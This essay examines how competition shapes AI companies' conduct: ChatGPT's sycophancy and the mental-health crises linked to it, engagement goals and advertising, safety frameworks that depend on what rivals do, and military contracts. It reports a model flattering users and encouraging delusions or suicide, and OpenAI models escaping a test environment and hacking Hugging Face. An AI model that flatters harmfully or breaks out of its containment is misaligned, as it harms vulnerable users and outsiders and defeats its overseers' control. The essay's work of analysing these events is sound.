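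Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot had told one man that he lived in a simulated reality and another that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Adam had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the danger predated the April update. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

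By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits from families who accused it of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) describes a further suit, which alleged that ChatGPT went from being a user's confidant to encouraging his suicide. Allegations in a lawsuit are weaker evidence of a company's motives than its own records. OpenAI and some others argue that nobody yet knows how much chatbots contribute to mental illness, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

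OpenAI's own estimates give some idea of how many people could be at risk. After August 2025 its staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Some people in any population that large will have such symptoms, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The company may also have missed people whose distress did not appear in their messages.

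OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already looked for effects on well-being in late 2024, by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. But it does mean that rising daily use is not a reliable sign that users are better off.

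In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. MIT researchers found that it did significantly better in simulated crises but gave weaker answers to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both groups compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's older model, so their results cannot show whether ChatGPT was more or less sycophantic than Gemini or Claude. In October, OpenAI said a further change had led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines.

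Many users disliked GPT-5. They called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend, so Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people and reported that they protested again. The corrections therefore had a commercial cost, at least among a small and very attached group.

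### The memos about competition

OpenAI was measuring how often people returned to ChatGPT before the company faced its strongest competition. Nick Turley, who runs the product, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month. He said some researchers objected because they did not see why use mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

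The clearest link to competition came in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to its internal messages. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. The Journal reported that OpenAI had used the same term in the spring for an emergency effort to reduce sycophancy.

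Google's position was improving quickly. Its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October, and in November it released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Altman issued a "code red" memo on December 1. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT."

The Journal's account of that memo connects Google's gains to the training method behind GPT-4o. Altman called for "better use of user signals", though staff had warned that relying too much on them could make a model unsafe. He also said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, and he wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Some doctors think personalisation can worsen a vulnerable user's condition. Executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model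 before its release.

A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. This is possible, since user signals can reveal slow, confusing or wrong answers as well as a taste for praise, and by then OpenAI had tests for sycophancy it had lacked in April. Reporters have quoted only parts of the memos. Those parts show that competition led OpenAI to give higher priority to use and user approval, but not that later versions flattered people more.

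OpenAI was also under financial pressure to grow, and would have been even if rivals were not taking its users. In the summer and autumn of 2025 it signed computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion, which it could not pay for unless revenue rose steeply. ChatGPT then missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

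### How the source of revenue changes the incentive

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten conversations a month as for a thousand, and each extra conversation uses more of the company's computing power. The company wants subscribers to renew, and they may do so because they find the chatbot useful or because they have become attached to it. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, which shows that subscriptions can also give a company a reason to cater to attachment.

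Businesses that buy a chatbot for their staff have more reason to want accurate answers, since bad work harms them. A company that sells advertising in its chatbot can earn money from each additional visit.

The code red delayed OpenAI's advertising project, so competition for users at first made the company put off a source of revenue. Six weeks after the code red, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test in which adults in the United States on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan would see labelled advertisements below some answers. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see people's conversations, and it barred advertisements near subjects such as mental health.

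The company also promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". This promise does not cover daily users, the measure that mattered in 2025. A product team can try to make more people return every day, as the October goal required, without trying to lengthen their conversations. OpenAI argues that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because it agrees with them, and a count of daily users does not show which reason applies.

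Advertising started small. By August 31, 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, while ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most about $1 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from someone who pays for Go all year. Asianet Newsable calculated that ads made up about 2.5% of the company's revenue. The annual rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday in November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

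OpenAI hopes to earn $100 billion from advertising by the end of the decade, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s $100 billion ad bet*. If the number of users stayed the same, OpenAI would have to earn about a hundred times as much from each user as it did in August. This could add to the pressure to increase use.

The way OpenAI charges may limit that pressure. By June 2026 its advertisers were spending most of their money on clicks, not views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026). A short question about which camera to buy may therefore earn OpenAI more than a long conversation about loneliness in which the user clicks on nothing. There is also no sign that advertising immediately made people spend longer on ChatGPT. The analysis firm Apptopia found that daily users' average time fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between early March and mid-May 2026,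 though Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* noted that the data did not link this fall to the advertisements.

Anthropic, by contrast, decided against advertising in Claude. In February 2026, its *Claude is a space to think* argued that even clearly separate advertisements would give the company a reason to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. The decision was easier for Anthropic because businesses and subscribers already paid for Claude. Anthropic did not rule out reversing it, and promised only to explain its reasons if it did. It publicised the decision with a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign against advertising in chatbots, according to PPC Land. Competition thus gave Anthropic a reason to publicise its restraint, although the campaign may have won customers whether or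 not Claude treated users better.

PPC Land (2026) noted that Google and Microsoft were already earning billions from AI-powered advertising when OpenAI announced its test. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the advertisements on its apps. All three companies could wait longer than OpenAI for a chatbot to pay for itself because they had profits from older businesses.

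### Adult content and companion bots

Companion bots, which act as friends or romantic partners, show the conflict between use and well-being most clearly. OpenAI faced this conflict before ChatGPT existed, when Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with their chatbots, ran on its technology in 2020. Some OpenAI researchers warned about emotional dependence, while other staff argued that adults should decide for themselves. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

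In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. The company also let users choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. xAI had already gone further with Grok, which offered flirtatious animated companions and a "Spicy" mode with looser limits on sexual content. If OpenAI had simply been matching xAI, its most permissive rival, it would have launched its own version quickly.

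OpenAI postponed its planned adult mode and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Staff worried about unhealthy attachments and about minors seeing sexual material, and investors thought the risks outweighed a fairly small commercial benefit, Android Authority reported. Investors had also seen users flood X with sexualised images of real people, including minors, made by xAI's Grok, which led to bans in some regions and threats of legal action, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

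Competition may have helped to stop the project. Thubron linked the decision to OpenAI's shift towards products for businesses, where Anthropic was gaining on it. Competing for consumers' time gives a company a reason to offer erotica, but such a product becomes a distraction and a risk to its reputation when the company is competing for corporate customers. The decision also shows that lawsuits and bad publicity can restrain a company without any agreement among its competitors.

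### Competition, growth or a mistake?

A technical mistake is the best explanation for ChatGPT's extreme flattery in April 2025. OpenAI combined changes that had looked harmless separately, had no test for the resulting flattery, and withdrew the update soon after seeing how it behaved with users. If OpenAI had wanted that much flattery, it would have had little reason to withdraw an update that had done well in its A/B test, though the complaints also threatened its reputation.

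The mistake does not explain why managers trusted the A/B test over their own experts, or why they had no test for sycophancy even though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's wish to grow explains more. The company had made return visits an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. No available account of the April decision mentions a rival's product. LM Arena had encouraged OpenAI to train on users' preferences, so competition probably played some part, but a chatbot company without rivals would also want users to return.

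Competition is a much better supported explanation for the decisions of October and December. Google had moved first, and the memos described competitive pressure and set goals for daily use and rankings. The effect on users is harder to establish. In 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o and shelved adult mode. It also reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in its new models, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. That last change suggests that users notice and dislike some attempts to keep them talking, in which case competition can discourage such attempts.

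Users are less able to protect themselves from flattery that they enjoy. In the models of an AI race, competition is dangerous because a company's choices harm others, but a flattering chatbot may harm the same person who prefers it, and that person's ratings and return visits won't reveal the problem. Regulators may add some outside pressure. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reported that in August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online platform and gave OpenAI four months to comply with duties that include reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

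## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new edition of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe dangers such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. The new edition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Ten months later, Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back any model it could not make safe, and adopted promises that depend largely on what its competitors do. These clauses show what each company would still have to do, and what it would be free to do, if a rival took fewer precautions.

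### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It rested on conditional promises, which worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, the model needs a stricter set of safeguards.
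4. If those safeguards are not ready, Anthropic does not train or deploy the model until they are.

The fourth step makes the others effective. When a model is finished but its safeguards are not, a manager has strong commercial reasons to release it anyway. If the company has promised to wait for the safeguards, finishing them late delays the product, so the company has a reason to start work on them early.

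Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, covers models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It requires strong protection against model theft and misuse. Anthropic defined this level in detail but left Level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it did not yet know what much stronger models would need.

In a February 2026 review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that the promise had worked at Level 3. The need to comply had pushed its staff to build more accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers, and the company put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies had added similar filters against biological weapons, which was the kind of race to the top Anthropic had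 hoped for.

The policy worked less well in other ways. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

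The higher levels posed a bigger problem because a company that had promised to wait for safeguards it could not build might have to stop for years. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's framework sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

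OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarised the clause on rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
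- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The framework lets OpenAI adjust its rules only for the capability concerned, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not let OpenAI relax its rules on biology. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim that it is still the more careful company, a requirement it included "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

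The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but it could still weaken them a lot. Suppose full safeguards score 100 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 30. OpenAI could then lower its own score to 35 and still be more protective. Other developers with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would determine how low the others could go.

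The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but "meaningfully" can be interpreted loosely. Suppose the rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a terrible attack from 1% to 10%. Looser safeguards at OpenAI might add another 0.2 percentage points, which looks negligible beside 10%. But if five developers each reason this way and add the same amount, together they add 1 percentage point, as much as the total risk before the rival's release.

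Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior safety staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. The group must consider, among other factors, the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. The four conditions apply when OpenAI lowers a requirement, but they do not clearly apply when the group decides that safeguards meet the existing requirement because similar models are already in use elsewhere.

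*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identified a related weakness. The post praised the new edition for a more sensible structure and for covering the danger that a misaligned model poses inside the company. But it objected that the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". A company under pressure has little need for a competitor clause if its standard is vague, because it can decide that weaker safeguards are enough.

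OpenAI also narrowed the framework's scope in 2025. It stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its product usage rules. It did not mention competitors as a reason.

Google DeepMind and Meta tied their safety policies to other companies' conduct in February 2025. Google DeepMind presented some of the measures in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Under its framework, Meta would consider whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a capability that people could already get from a rival's model would count for less.

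### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy took effect on February 24, 2026, in the same week as the company's confrontation with the Pentagon.

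The two lists differ greatly for the most dangerous models. One threshold covers AI that could, for example, significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support create weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such a model make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not steal it or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

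An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that involve competitors.

In the first case, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

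In the second case, competitors are close but careful. This case applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every company that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those companies' protection, and delay if it has to.

The third clause applies when a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. The clause puts a small race to the top in writing, since one company's improvement obliges another to try to match it.

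The three clauses do not cover the case where a close competitor is careless, which is when a race to the bottom would occur.

| When Anthropic has a highly capable model | Does it promise to delay if the risk is not contained? |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can show that the risk is contained | Yes, until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
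| At least one close competitor cannot show this | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell which case applies | No fixed promise; it uses its judgement |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to judge its rivals. OpenAI can relax its usual requirements only after proving that a rival is careless, so they stay in place if it is unsure. But Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or safe, so the promise may not apply when it is unsure.

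The definition of "highly capable" also narrows the promises. It covers only AI that can automate or greatly speed up research, and Anthropic's tests for it focus on AI research. A model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate AI research would not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic does say it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for such models whatever its rivals do.

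Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the same three situations. In April, Anthropic added a passage saying that it may also hold back a model in other cases and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This covers the missing case in principle, but it is much weaker than a promise to pause. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

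The later versions also changed the test for a highly capable model. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The version 3.4 test is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double its previous best pace, with automation plausibly a major cause.

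Doubling the pace is a demanding test because progress compounds. If more chips and better methods normally multiply developers' effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount. It argued that the resulting steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. A company could still rely heavily on AI for its research before this part of the test applied.

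### Does pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on all developers together. If one company paused to make its models safe while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if the company had not paused.

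The argument is sound under some conditions, which a simple sum can show. Let *a* be the danger that the careful company's own models add. Let *c* be the danger it adds by making its rivals hurry, and let *r* be the amount by which its research and example make its rivals' models safer. Carrying on is safer than pausing only if

*r* > *a* + *c*.

Suppose rivals' models would carry a 6% risk of catastrophe if the careful company stopped. If it carries on, its own models add 2 percentage points and the extra competition adds 1, but its research removes 4. The total is about 5%, so carrying on is slightly safer. If its research removes only 1 point, the total is 8% and the company should have stopped.

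Anthropic emphasises *r* in its argument and says little about *c*. This matters because competitive pressure is a main source of danger in the models of an AI race. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down unilaterally reduces the danger somewhat, partly because its rivals slow down too, but most of the danger remains. However, the developers in Gan's model are all alike, so it does not test what happens when the most careful company stops.

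Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals are close enough to take the lead from a company that pauses, less careful than that company, and unlikely to slow down in response. The first assumption can be checked to some extent, and Anthropic allows for it by promising to wait when it is far ahead. The second is harder to check because companies keep much of their safety work and their newest models secret. Whether the third holds depends partly on what the pausing company does, since publishing evidence of danger along with the pause might persuade a government to restrain everyone. Persuading governments in this way was one aim of Anthropic's original policy.

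Every company could use the argument at once. Each of three developers might sincerely believe that it is the most careful, and at least two of them would be wrong. All three would continue, each citing the other two as the reason, even if each would have stopped had the others stopped too. This is the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each company expects the others to do.

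Anthropic's second clause could help in that situation because it commits the company to being careful if everyone else is. If all the leading developers made the same promise and could check one another, none would have to fear waiting alone. But the clause applies only if there is strong evidence about competitors, so if each company waits for the others to prove themselves first, none will start. Anthropic says that such promises depend on developers making their safety work visible, and that it would be best for outside bodies to judge every developer's case for safety.

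### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to disclose more. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that explains the dangers it has considered, its test results, its protections, and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It must also say when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

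The rules are stricter when Anthropic justifies a decision by what its rivals are doing. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must describe how its models and protections compare with competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects to do by going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, as well as by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

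This disclosure rule is better than an unexplained exception because readers can check whether Anthropic was right about its rivals, and the company cannot rely on the argument about careless competitors without saying so. But the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to estimate how much its own progress makes those rivals hurry, which is the *c* in the sum above. The rule also does not prevent a release, even if the report is alarming.

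The other main addition is outside review. Anthropic must get at least one outside reviewer when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning but cannot block a model. When the policy took effect, Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review, though the company was already running trials of the process.

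Later versions strengthened these checks in some ways and weakened them in others. From April 2026, the trust could demand an outside review and had to approve the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it had removed something from a public report. The same update reduced the number of employees entitled to the complete report. Under version 3.0, this had included all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 guarantees access to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly edited copy. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable security concern, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if Anthropic keeps something important out of a report.

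The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search those records for threats. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding, but hopes they will motivate its staff as the old requirements did. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic developed the filters it is proud of to meet a requirement for releasing a model.

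### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In its policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", which supports the view that competition caused it. Companies rarely say so directly that competition has altered a safety rule.

But Anthropic was preparing for a danger it expected, and did not claim a careless rival had already overtaken it. It wrote in February that the situation "has not yet arisen", and kept the same words in July. The policy also mentions no competitor or lost customer. Google had made its policy conditional too, even though it has a large advertising business to fall back on, which suggests that Anthropic's dependence on AI revenue was not the only reason for the change.

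In its February announcement, Anthropic gave more weight to causes other than competition: the difficulty of interpreting tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. The first and third would have troubled even a company with no rivals, because its biology tests would have been just as ambiguous and it could not have reached RAND's highest level of security either.

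A monopolist could have waited, though. The technical problems made Anthropic likely to miss its own requirements, but competition helps to explain why it chose to let itself proceed if it did. Its leaders had also believed since the company's founding that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which gave them another reason to proceed.

Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. The October 2024 version, which came before the Google DeepMind and OpenAI clauses of 2025, already allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 made that exception the basis of the policy.

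Anthropic can fairly say that it changed the rule openly and before it needed to. It could have kept the promise in name by defining Levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. However, outsiders lost the chance to see whether Anthropic would keep the promise when doing so became difficult. Withdrawing a promise before it is tested also makes a company's next promise less reassuring.

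### What happened under pressure

The wording of a framework matters less if the company hurries the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the April 2025 update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. In announcing the update, OpenAI defended its increasing use of automated tests by saying that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training, and that its tests had to keep up.

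Shorter tests are not always worse, since a computer can repeat overnight thousands of questions that experts once asked by hand. But some dangers take time to assess, as Anthropic's laboratory trial shows. OpenAI's framework allows for laboratory studies and outside evaluations when automated tests leave doubt, and treats any single test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. If a proper assessment takes longer than the time between model releases, a company that insists on finishing it must give up a release or keep its safeguards on in the meantime. Anthropic kept its safeguards on when it was unsure whether a model posed a biological danger, which let it keep selling its products while still guarding against that danger.

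Companies also decide what counts as a new model that needs its own published assessment. In 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a more powerful version of its o3 system, without a separate safety report. But it measured the biological abilities of the "pro" version of GPT-5 because the main model was close to a threshold. OpenAI's framework allows both choices, since it covers every frontier model but covers updates to an existing model only if they bring unexpectedly large gains or make the earlier assessment out of date.

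In August 2026, OpenAI had evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Some of its other models had also recently broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the framework had committed OpenAI to such a pause, and this was the first time the company had stopped any development over safety.

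OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation of the company's models and much wider monitoring, which took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" but did not use the episode to relax its rules. It did not mention rivals' safeguards or the clause that lets it respond to them. That clause requires a public acknowledgement, so OpenAI could not properly have invoked it without saying so.

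This counts against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which no company will accept a delay that its rivals avoid. It is weaker evidence that the framework alone can hold a company back, because the hacking incident gave OpenAI other reasons to act. Its models had attacked outsiders, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

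The episode is also a limited test of Anthropic's argument. OpenAI stopped some work while its competitors continued, and stopped again in September. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged that the September pause hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A company can evidently withstand that for a few weeks. But Anthropic was concerned about a pause long enough to lose the lead to a careless developer, and neither pause showed what would happen in that case.

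OpenAI did not meet one of its own expectations. In its 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, *Path to Astra* stated that Astra had reached that level, and still linked to the framework announced in April 2025. In August, the company had said only that it would "evolve" the framework. It had tightened its practices by then, so Astra did have new safeguards, but the public rules lagged behind those practices.

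In the autumn, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. OpenAI said that these requirements slow its releases. The November safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that the High and Critical thresholds stayed in use. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting that its newest model had reached the High threshold for improving AI, but doubted that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

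### How far the law limits a retreat

Until recently, a developer could weaken or abandon its framework and face only criticism. This has begun to change with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which call for frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If they make an important change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine them for violations.

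These rules make it harder for a company to weaken its safety commitments quietly, but it can still do so openly. SB 53 does not set a required level of safety or specify when a company must pause. A developer can write a modest framework and comply with it fully. It can also change an ambitious framework because of its rivals, as long as it explains the change. This requirement resembles OpenAI's condition that it must publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

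The companies have also separated their legal duties from their broader promises. Anthropic keeps a compliance document apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), for the California law and the European code. OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go further than the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones in some cases where a model might escape human oversight.

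This separation may leave the most ambitious promises with the least legal protection. If a regulator can enforce only the compliance document, a company could drop a voluntary promise to pause without breaking the law. But companies would set fewer goals if they feared a fine for each one they missed. To stop rivals from pushing one another to lower their standards, legislators would have to put some minimum safeguards into the law itself, so that each company had to meet them regardless of what its rivals did.

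## Military contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can use the law to stop competing companies from lowering their standards, but it can also push those standards down as a customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. A federal ban followed, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified work. This seems to support the substitution argument, the claim that refusing a customer on principle is pointless because a rival will step in.

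### How earlier limits on military use fell

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted those words, though it still barred people from using its tools to develop weapons or hurt anyone. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted rules "easy to remember and apply", and some national security work fit its mission. OpenAI did not mention competition with other companies or between countries.

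Meta had barred military uses of Llama, the language models it lets anyone download. On November 4, 2024, it made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that it was in America's interest for American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". He was describing competition between countries, but Meta also had a commercial interest in that outcome because Llama was the best-known American open model.

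In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. They too were referring to competition between countries, and they named no rival company.

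Companies have a reason to prefer this explanation, because helping their country against China sounds better than chasing a competitor's contracts. Commercial rivalry may also have mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company has supported the military since June 2024, which was before Meta or Google changed its rules. Pressure from a new administration explains these changes less well than it explains the change to Meta's speech rules, because OpenAI acted under President Biden, Meta acted the day before the 2024 election, and only Google acted after Trump took office.

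### The contest for government customers in 2025

The Pentagon hired Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025 to supply AI models for military work, DW reported. Anthropic's agreement, awarded in July, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Hiring four companies let the Pentagon compare their models and avoid depending on any one of them.

The companies also offered their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government.

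| Company | Product | Announced | Price per agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2025 | $1 for a year |
| Anthropic | Claude | August 2025 | $1 for a year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | August 2025 | $0.47 |
| xAI | Grok | September 2025 | $0.42 for 18 months |

At an ordinary price, such as $20 per person per month, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $2.4 million a year. The companies were probably selling at a loss to win later business, since switching is expensive once an agency has trained its staff on a chatbot and built tools around it. They may also have wanted the administration's goodwill. The difference between 47 and 42 cents is negligible for an agency's budget, but with it xAI could advertise the lowest price of the four.

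Government business was growing fast enough to justify losing money on it at first. Anthropic's annualized public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. The company expected it to reach several hundred million dollars during 2026 and billions within five years, according to the March court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

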